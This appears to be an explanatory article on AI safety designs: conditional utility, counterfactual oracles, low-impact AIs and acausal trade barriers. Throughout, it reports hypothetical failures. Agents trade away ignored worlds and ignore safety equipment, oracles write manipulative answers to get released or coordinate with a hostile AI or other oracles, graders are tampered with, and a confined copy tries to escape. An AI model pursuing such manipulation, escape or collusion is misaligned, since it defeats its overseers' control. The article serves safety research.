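Many ordinary decisions have the same structure as the bet. Suppose an action gains G in the counted worlds and loses L in the ignored ones, compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability of X, an agent that cared equally about all worlds would take the action when

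p × G > (1 − p) × L

The conditional agent takes the bet whenever the gain G is above zero. Its utility function doesn't limit the loss L, so the possible damage depends only on what the agent is able to do.

The warehouse agent, whose utility is constant if a fire breaks out, would sell the fire extinguishers for scrap. It would also lock the emergency exits at night to prevent £1 of theft, even with people working inside. Giving human life enormous weight in u wouldn't change this, because u counts only in worlds without a fire, where the locked exits kill nobody.

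The agent could also sell insurance. Suppose it offers neighbours a policy that pays £10,000 if the warehouse burns down that night. With a 0.1% risk of fire, the policy costs £10 on average to honour, but the agent will sell it for £1. If it sells a hundred a night, it takes in £100 and its owner loses an average of £900 a night overall. The owner is unlikely to notice this soon, because the chance of a hundred nights without a fire is about 90%, and by then the agent has made £10,000. The owner of an agent with a rare X would probably discover the problem at the first bet, but this owner may see months of steady profit before a loss of £1 million.

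The agent can also use its owner's property to buy help. It could promise a contractor the whole warehouse if there is a fire, in return for a small discount on tonight's repairs. If X is rare, other people find such promises even more attractive because they regard the payment as almost certain. An agent that acts as if Fallenstein's signal will fail could promise someone all its assets if the signal gets through, in return for an hour of their time. The agent receives the help before the event, so it benefits in the counted worlds and pays only in the ignored ones.

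Safety equipment is an obvious thing for these agents to give up. *Human Control* notes that agents with utility indifference need not have any incentive to preserve equipment used only during shutdown, or to make sure they receive the correct instruction. The paper describes an improved method, causal indifference, which evaluates the agent's plans under each possible instruction as if something outside the system had set it. The agent then has no reason to influence the instruction, but it does prepare for every possible one. It still has no incentive to keep the person giving the instructions properly informed. Because causal indifference makes the agent care about every case, it doesn't help a designer who needs the agent to disregard one.

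### The objection that the agent would accept any harm

A reader of Armstrong's noisy-wire thought experiment objected to running a copy of an AI with such a utility function because, in the world without a miracle, the copy would trade away "anything at all" to do better in the world where a miracle happens. The reader added that the copy would presumably try to get out if its makers had confined it.

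Another reader replied that the copy was only a way of finding out what the original AI would do if it held a false belief, so any worry about escape would apply equally to the original. This is a fair answer to the point about confinement, to the extent that the copy has the same aims in the counted worlds as the original. But the original might hold back from a harmful action because the action would harm the real world. The copy doesn't have this reason, since it almost certainly lives in a world that it ignores.

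The reply doesn't answer the more general objection. The agent is indifferent to people in the ignored worlds, so it won't give up even a tiny gain in the counted worlds to hurt them or to spare them. A capable agent with many options will often find that a harmful one is slightly better in the counted worlds, and it will choose that one.

### Limiting the stakes

A designer could limit how much the agent can lose. If the agent controls only £100 and can't borrow or make binding promises, the businessperson can win only £100, which may be an acceptable loss. The limit has to apply to the agent's total losses, because an agent limited to £100 per bet would make ten thousand bets. A limit on money also doesn't solve the problem of the locked exits.

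Even if u can only range from zero to one, the conditional agent will give up everything in the ignored worlds for a gain of a billionth in the counted ones. An upper limit on utility therefore doesn't prevent this kind of recklessness, though it does rule out the enormous prizes that make tiny probabilities attractive.

The designer could instead limit the harm by allowing only actions that leave people in the ignored worlds at least as well off, on average, as if the agent had done nothing. *Human Control* uses a similar condition for shutdown, calling an agent cautious if people can always shut it down without ending up worse off than some neutral level. This prevents the agent from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. The designer's condition would block Fallenstein's bet, the cheap insurance and the locked exits. But the designer must be able to measure how well off people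 are, and the agent will sacrifice whatever the measure leaves out. It will also be willing to give up any surplus. If its work would earn the owner £500 in the ignored worlds, it can stake the £500 and still meet the condition.

### Forbidding bets

A rule against betting would have to cover much more than wagers. The agent could get the same result by selling insurance, giving guarantees, taking a loan it must repay only if X fails, or buying shares in a company that prospers only if X holds. If the rule takes the form of a penalty, the designer must also charge it in the counted worlds, because a fine in an ignored world doesn't lower the agent's utility.

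The agent would then have a reason to look for transactions that the rule doesn't mention. Soares and colleagues argue that programmers who build a system to look for ways of harming them have already made a mistake, even if they expect the search to fail. And no rule about transactions would stop the agent from selling the fire extinguishers, because that is an ordinary sale.

### Choosing a better condition

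The last option is to choose X so that the counted and ignored worlds call for the same precautions. The designer wants these worlds to differ only in what the agent should disregard. If they didn't differ at all, the agent would behave like an ordinary u-maximiser and the device would achieve nothing.

The warehouse owner wanted the agent to leave firefighting to a separate system. A better X for this purpose than "no fire breaks out" would be "the separate system puts out any fire within a minute", provided the agent can't affect how well the system works. If the system succeeds 99 times in 100, nearly all fires happen in counted worlds, and the as-if weight on a fire is about 0.099%, almost the same as its true probability. Suppose u assigns a loss of £100,000 to the danger of a locked exit during a one-minute fire. Locking the exits then costs the agent about £99 on average and saves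 £1, so it leaves them open. It still has no reason to spend money on fighting the fire itself. But it prepares only for short fires, so it will do nothing to protect the building next door from a fire that lasts all night.

The new condition doesn't prevent bets. The agent will now sell insurance that pays only if a fire lasts longer than a minute, and it will still charge too little. A contract that depends on X makes the counted and ignored worlds different, however similar they are otherwise.

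Even the miracle in the noisy wire has this weakness. After "ON" comes out, the first AI acts sensibly because the real world looks just like the counted worlds. But if a sealed instrument has recorded how the gas molecules moved, the first AI can bet everything it has that the record will show a miracle. The designer can prevent this by ensuring that no record of the gas is kept, so that nobody could ever settle such a bet. But the first AI would have an incentive to install a recorder beforehand, even though the record wouldn't help it choose its other actions.

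The first AI could also bet on what will come out of the wire before the signal arrives. Suppose it stakes £1 million that the code won't be "ON". The as-if weight on losing is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so a prize of one penny is more than enough to make the bet worth taking. When "ON" comes out, the first AI has lost the money in every counted world that remains. It now wants to do useful work alongside the second AI, as the designer intended, but has no resources left to do so.

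## Uses in question-answering systems and low-impact designs

The first AI in the noisy wire example loses its money because it can bet before the signal arrives and must keep working afterwards. An oracle that writes one answer and then shuts down has much less opportunity to do either. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe such a system in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* and call it a counterfactual oracle.

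Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release, and release brings the highest possible reward. An ordinary reward-maximiser would pick that answer. If the operators always switched the oracle off before reading its answer, it would have no reason to pick that one, but no reason to be helpful either. They therefore hide a small random share of the answers from everyone and reward the oracle only for those. Hiding an answer is called an erasure event. Here X is the erasure, the ignored worlds are those where somebody reads the answer, and c is zero. Armstrong had sketched the arrangement in February 2015 as an example of a random event that an AI cannot manipulate.

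### One episode with an erasure rate of 1%

Suppose someone asks what a company's profit will be next quarter. The company will earn £6 million if nobody publishes a forecast. A published forecast sways investors and customers, so the profit becomes 70% of that £6 million plus 60% of the forecast.

The oracle writes its answer into a sealed store, and a random device then determines what happens to it. In 99 cases out of 100, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer. In the remaining case, nobody reads it. Instead, an automatic grader waits for the company's results, compares them with the answer and rewards the oracle, and the episode ends. In this example, the reward is 100 points minus the square of the forecast's error in millions, or zero if the answer contains no forecast.

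| Answer | Reward if erased | Expected reward | Profit if people read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6 million | 100 | 1 | £7.8 million |
| £10.5 million | 79.75 | 0.7975 | £10.5 million |
| A plea for release | 0 | 0 | Not a forecast |

An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would answer £10.5 million, the only forecast that would come true once published. The counterfactual oracle answers £6 million. A plea for release might well persuade a reader, but this oracle gets no reward when someone reads its answer.

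The payment is a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the highest average reward for reporting its true expectation. If profits of £4 million and £8 million were equally likely without a forecast, the oracle would still do best to answer £6 million.

The drawback of the design is that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this by training a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Profits ranged from 0 to 25 when the forecast was unpublished, and publication changed them by the formula above. The network learned only from erased episodes. Its error fell to zero on these episodes but not on published forecasts, where even a perfectly trained network would have a mean squared error of about 19 by the formula. The network had no way to manipulate anyone, so the experiment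 doesn't show whether a system with that ability would refrain from using it.

The difference between the two worlds is useful for some questions. Holtman points out that people who ask about future risks hope to act on the warning and make the forecast false. An oracle that describes what would happen without the warning gives them what they need. In Holtman's version of the design, erasures happen only in the oracle's planning world, so the operators don't have to discard any real answers.

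The gap can also show how far a published forecast could influence events. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, suggests asking a predictor for two forecasts, one that assumes an erasure and one that doesn't, and comparing them. For the company above, the forecasts would be £6 million and £10.5 million, which is a warning that publishing a forecast could change the outcome a good deal.

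### Why the episode ends before anyone reads

The counterfactual oracle finishes writing its answer before the random device produces its result, so it avoids the warehouse agent's trouble with later evidence. If people are going to read the answer, the oracle shuts down before they do. If the device erases the answer, the oracle may keep running until the grader rewards it, but in that case X is true.

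Suppose the operators left the oracle running instead of shutting it down, and asked it a second question the next day, rewarding both answers only if the first had been erased. Its first forecast now appears in its news feed. That forecast could have been erased only if a journalist happened to invent the same figure or someone forged the feed, so the oracle's second forecast would describe a world where one of those things happened. Shutting the oracle down avoids this problem without improving its reasoning.

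The safeguard fails if the oracle's utility includes later episodes. Suppose there are 1,000 episodes, each answer has a 1% chance of being erased before anyone reads it, and an honest answer earns 0.9 points when erased. Answering honestly every time earns about 9 points in expectation. If the first answer could persuade a reader to give the oracle one point in every later episode, it would earn about 989 points in expectation, because there is a 99% chance that somebody will read it. When an answer is read, the oracle's utility for that episode is constant, but the answer can still affect its utility in later episodes.

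A reader of *oracle paper*, Armstrong's forum post announcing the design, described an oracle that gives the same manipulative answer to every question until someone reads it. Armstrong replied that designers choose the oracle's reward and can define it over a single episode. This is a good answer for an agent that pursues exactly the reward it is given, but it is less reassuring for a trained system, whose goals depend on what training happened to produce.

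Commenters on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a 2019 post by Wei Dai, discussed this difficulty. One imagined a training rule that leaves a model unchanged when it succeeds in an episode and scrambles its parameters when it fails. The rule is applied to one episode at a time, yet the models that stay unchanged longest are those whose behaviour also secures success in later episodes. The commenter later decided that this argument didn't seem to apply to common training methods. Another said that most algorithms in use are known to optimise reward within episodes, at least roughly. A third thought that a model might still learn a goal that extends to later episodes, because such a goal is more natural than one that stops at an artificial boundary.

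### What people can ask, and how often

The grader must be able to mark an answer that nobody has seen. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment works. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if, after an erasure, people test the treatment and give the grader the result. At an erasure rate of 1%, people must be ready to find the answer themselves for about one question in a hundred.

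In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in a forum post, *Contest*, for good questions to ask an oracle. His own example was a choice among a million research projects. The operators commit that, if they don't see the oracle's answer, they will fund two random teams for a year and compare the results. They ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat its rival. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* reports that the best entries for this kind of oracle asked it to predict what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult piece of work. Dai won that prize, and one of his entries asked for the most popular posts on an AI safety forum over some future period, as people would have written them without the oracle's help.

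After an erasure, the operators must not put the same question to another oracle. If they did so in the company example, people would read the second oracle's answer 99 times in 100. That answer would be £6 million, and publishing it would raise the profit to £7.8 million. The first oracle would predict this and answer about £7.78 million. Its answer would then depend on a published forecast, because the second oracle could influence readers in the worlds that count towards the first oracle's utility.

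A reader of Armstrong's announcement suggested letting the oracle assume that all its future answers would go unread too. Armstrong preferred to limit repeated questions. If each erasure has a 1% chance, three in a row have a one-in-a-million chance, and by then the person asking would probably be frustrated and behaving oddly. Every forecast would describe a world containing that person. Christiano's advice to condition on reasonably likely events also applies here, and conditioning on a single erasure with a 1% chance follows it.

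### Learning from one answer in a hundred

In machine-learning terms, Dai explained, an erasure means that the system will use the current episode for training. After the system answers, a random draw decides whether the answer becomes training data. If the system can't predict the draw, it can't behave well in training and differently in use. Ordinary training followed by deployment doesn't rule this out, because the questions may change after deployment.

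The guarantee makes training slow if erasures are rare. At an erasure rate of 1%, collecting 500 training examples takes about 50,000 questions. A commenter on *problems with counterfactual oracles* worried that an untrained oracle, which tries answers more or less at random, might produce a message that gets it released. Another thought the chance of this was infinitesimal, since nothing pushes the oracle towards such messages. The first commenter also argued that the many zero rewards from published answers could interfere with learning. Dai suggested skipping the learning step in those episodes, and the commenter agreed that this would work. Training the oracle in isolation beforehand would also help with the slow start.

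The security of the grader is harder to establish. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that the grader is a physical machine, which the oracle could in principle tamper with. Dai first replied that the grader could be very simple, only measuring the distance between a stored answer and an independently obtained figure. But he came to think that a system that aims for a small error might still try to change the figure instead of predicting it. The designer needs a system that tries to be accurate while acting as if it had no influence on the figure, which Dai called a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce. He thought Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong or misleading to call their designs both safe and useful.

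### Bargains in the counted worlds

Erasing the oracle's answer prevents people from reading it in the worlds that count, but other parties may still have an interest in what it says. A forum user, cousin_it, raised this problem in the comments on the contest. Suppose an oracle forecasts a year ahead, and in the worlds where its answer is erased, a hostile AI takes power within the year. The hostile AI can open the sealed store and control the figure that the grader looks up. It could choose to give the oracle a perfect score only if the answer would have led readers to build the hostile AI.

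The hostile AI gains nothing in its own world from this deal, so it must be willing to act to benefit its counterpart in a world where the answer was read. If it is, the oracle has a reason to write a manipulative answer even though it cares only about erased episodes. If several oracles' forecasting periods overlap, each could pass the message to an earlier one. Cousin_it accepted a partial remedy, which is to stop using all oracles for the length of the forecast whenever an erasure occurs. This prevents oracles from relaying the message, but a hostile AI that arises within a single forecasting period could still send a message back one step.

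Two oracles could break this design even if no hostile AI exists yet. In *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong describes how each could include in its answer a design for an AI that would reward the other. If the device erases the first oracle's answer, people will still read the second's 99 times in 100, and the AI they build from it can reward the first. Neither oracle gains from its own message, so each has to reason that the other, thinking in the same way, will do whatever it does. Armstrong concedes that oracles that reason like this break the design, though whether real ones would depends on how they make decisions and on the precautions around them. A comment on Armstrong's piece points out that building only one oracle isn't enough if it suspects that there are others.

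### Two AIs and an asteroid

A low-impact AI is meant to do a job while leaving the rest of the world much as it would have been. Armstrong and Levinstein give such an AI the utility function

U = u − μR

where u is a bounded utility for the job, R measures the AI's impact and μ sets the weight of the penalty. One version of R looks at millions or billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. It asks how much the probability of any combination of them differs between worlds where the AI was switched on and worlds where it wasn't.

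The penalty has a drawback, since people build AIs to have an impact. Lowering μ gradually until the AI does something useful is risky, because the first setting at which it acts at all may already be dangerous. Armstrong and Levinstein instead look for ways to permit one particular large effect.

One way to let a low-impact AI be useful is to condition its impact penalty on success. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks. If the AI is off, a stock is chosen at random instead. The owner makes an announcement if the chosen stock beats all the others. The penalty compares only worlds where the owner makes the announcement, so the AI can make the announcement far more likely without being penalized for doing so. But what happens afterward must still resemble what would have happened if a random pick had won by luck.

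Conditional utility offers another way to get a large impact from low-impact AIs. If an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it, a single low-impact AI will refuse to aim the laser, because saving the planet is a very large impact. Armstrong's 2015 post *high impact from low impact* divides the task between two AIs, one supplying the laser's x-coordinate and the other its y-coordinate. The x-AI's utility varies only in the very unlikely worlds where the y-AI is off or something scrambles the y-AI's signal. In those worlds the laser will miss anyway because it lacks a correct y-coordinate, so the correct x-coordinate changes almost nothing and the x-AI supplies it. The y-AI reasons in the same way about the x-AI. Both are almost certainly running, so the laser hits the asteroid, in a world that neither AI's utility takes into account.

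Readers found several gaps in this reasoning. One noted that people might get the right y-coordinate some other way. If the y-AI fails an hour before an impact, they will try hard to replace it. If they have a 1% chance of succeeding, the correct x-coordinate raises Earth's chance of survival by about one percentage point in the counted worlds, and a strict enough penalty would stop the x-AI from supplying it.

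Another reader imagined the x-AI starting a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware, and selling only to people who won't want their money back before the asteroid strikes. In the worlds the AI counts, the asteroid kills the investors and destroys the evidence, so the scheme has little impact. In the real world, the investors survive and lose their money. This is another case of an agent sacrificing the worlds it ignores. In a comment under Armstrong (2017), in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas*, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy warned that if the AI has to work out the physics for itself, the "correct" coordinate might achieve its purpose through a mechanism nobody intended. She added that if people already have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can use a safer system that only solves the equations.

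### When each AI sees the other running

The scheme depends on keeping the AIs apart. Armstrong and Levinstein say that if the AIs are robots that can walk around and meet, each must act as if the other were off while watching it move. They expect complicated explanations and behaviour that is "likely to become undefined".

If what the robot sees is still consistent with a world where its utility counts, it has a best action, but the designer may not be able to predict it. Suppose that when the y-AI fails to start, engineers launch a backup robot one time in a hundred, and someone leaves a moving dummy in its place one time in ten thousand. When the x-robot sees what looks like the y-robot, its as-if weight on the backup is about 99%, so it acts as if a correct y-coordinate is on its way. The correct x-coordinate would then save the Earth, which is the kind of impact the x-robot has to avoid,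 so it may refuse to aim, even though the designer wanted it to ignore the other robot.

An AI that stays in its box can cause the same trouble by building a robot. In *high impact from low impact continued*, Armstrong calls it a critical flaw that the x-AI could build a robot that aims properly if the y-AI is off but does something else entirely if the y-AI is on. He suggests also requiring that even a superintelligent observer of the x-AI's output be unable to work out that the y-AI's state mattered to the x-AI. If a robot was safe with the y-AI off, and its program didn't depend on whether the y-AI was on, it would probably be safe with the y-AI on too.

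*Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* develops this into a task for the y-AI, which must get the correct y-coordinate to the laser and have a low impact if the x-AI is off. It must also express its robot's goals in natural categories whose probabilities don't change too much with the x-AI's state. The goals can't refer to seeing an x-robot, because that is almost impossible if the x-AI is off and almost certain if it is on, so the robot should keep aiming even if it sees one. The goals can refer to the asteroid, because the laser is imperfect and reduces the chance of a collision only about tenfold. If that chance falls from 90% to 9%, the chance of a miss rises from 10% to 91%, and both changes are well within Armstrong's hundredfold limit.

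Readers noticed a contradiction in the post. Armstrong had originally written that the y-AI's low-impact goal was so strong that, with the x-AI off, it would oppose the laser receiving the correct y-coordinate. A few lines later, the y-AI built a robot to supply that coordinate. Armstrong agreed that the first statement was a mistake and deleted it. He had meant that the y-AI would oppose sending the correct y-coordinate if the correct x-coordinate were there too. With the x-AI off, the laser misses, so sending the correct y-coordinate does not conflict with the low-impact goal.

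The correction removes the contradiction in the counted worlds, but one reader still doubted that the robot could rely on the x-AI being off to conclude that aiming is harmless, since it must behave identically whether or not the x-AI is on. Armstrong acknowledged that the two aims are in tension once both AIs are running, and said the construction was an attempt to extend them to that case anyway. Its success there depends on the limit, which must let the robot change the asteroid's course while ruling out disasters. The laser is hypothetical, and Armstrong and Levinstein report no experiments with any of their low-impact designs.

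### A barrier to trade between agents that never meet

Several of Armstrong's proposals depend on AIs not cooperating with one another. Keeping them apart may not be enough, because two agents that reason alike can predict each other's actions and cooperate without contact. This is called acausal trade. In *Acausal trade barriers*, Armstrong says he is confused by the general idea and works with a simple case.

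Clippy is an agent that values only paperclips, and Stapley is an agent that values only staples. Each can make either one of the items it values or ten of the items the other values. Since they reason identically, they will make the same choice. Both choose to make the other's items, because each then gets ten items it values instead of one.

Now let X be the event that someone switches Clippy on, which is almost certain, and let p be the number of paperclips. Armstrong replaces Clippy's utility with

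p′ = p − E(p | not X)

The subtracted term is the number of paperclips expected if Clippy had never been switched on. It uses a rare event to measure what Clippy would have received anyway. Unlike conditional utility, it doesn't make influence over any set of worlds worthless. If both agents are generous, Stapley makes ten paperclips whether or not Clippy exists, because it can't check whether Clippy does, so p′ is about 10 − 10 = 0. If both are selfish, Clippy makes one paperclip that would not otherwise exist, so p′ is 1 − 0 = 1. If Stapley's utility is changed in the same way, both agents choose to be selfish.

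This still holds when Clippy knows it is running, provided the designer specifies in advance how to calculate the subtracted term. The term can't be updated on Clippy's observations, because those observations don't occur in any world where Clippy stayed off.

A reader complained that Armstrong had simply changed the payoffs until the agents stopped cooperating. Armstrong replied that the formula removes whatever an agent gains from such trades, even if the designer doesn't know what the gain is. Another reader thought Clippy might replace other paperclip-makers with its own machines so that the machines' output would count as its achievement.

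The barrier also fails against a partner who can find out whether Clippy is on. Such a partner can make ten paperclips if Clippy exists and none if it doesn't. The subtracted term is then zero, generosity is worth ten to Clippy again, and the trade resumes. Armstrong accepts that the barrier similarly can't stop counterfactual oracles from bargaining with each other, because an AI built from their answers could probably see what each had written.
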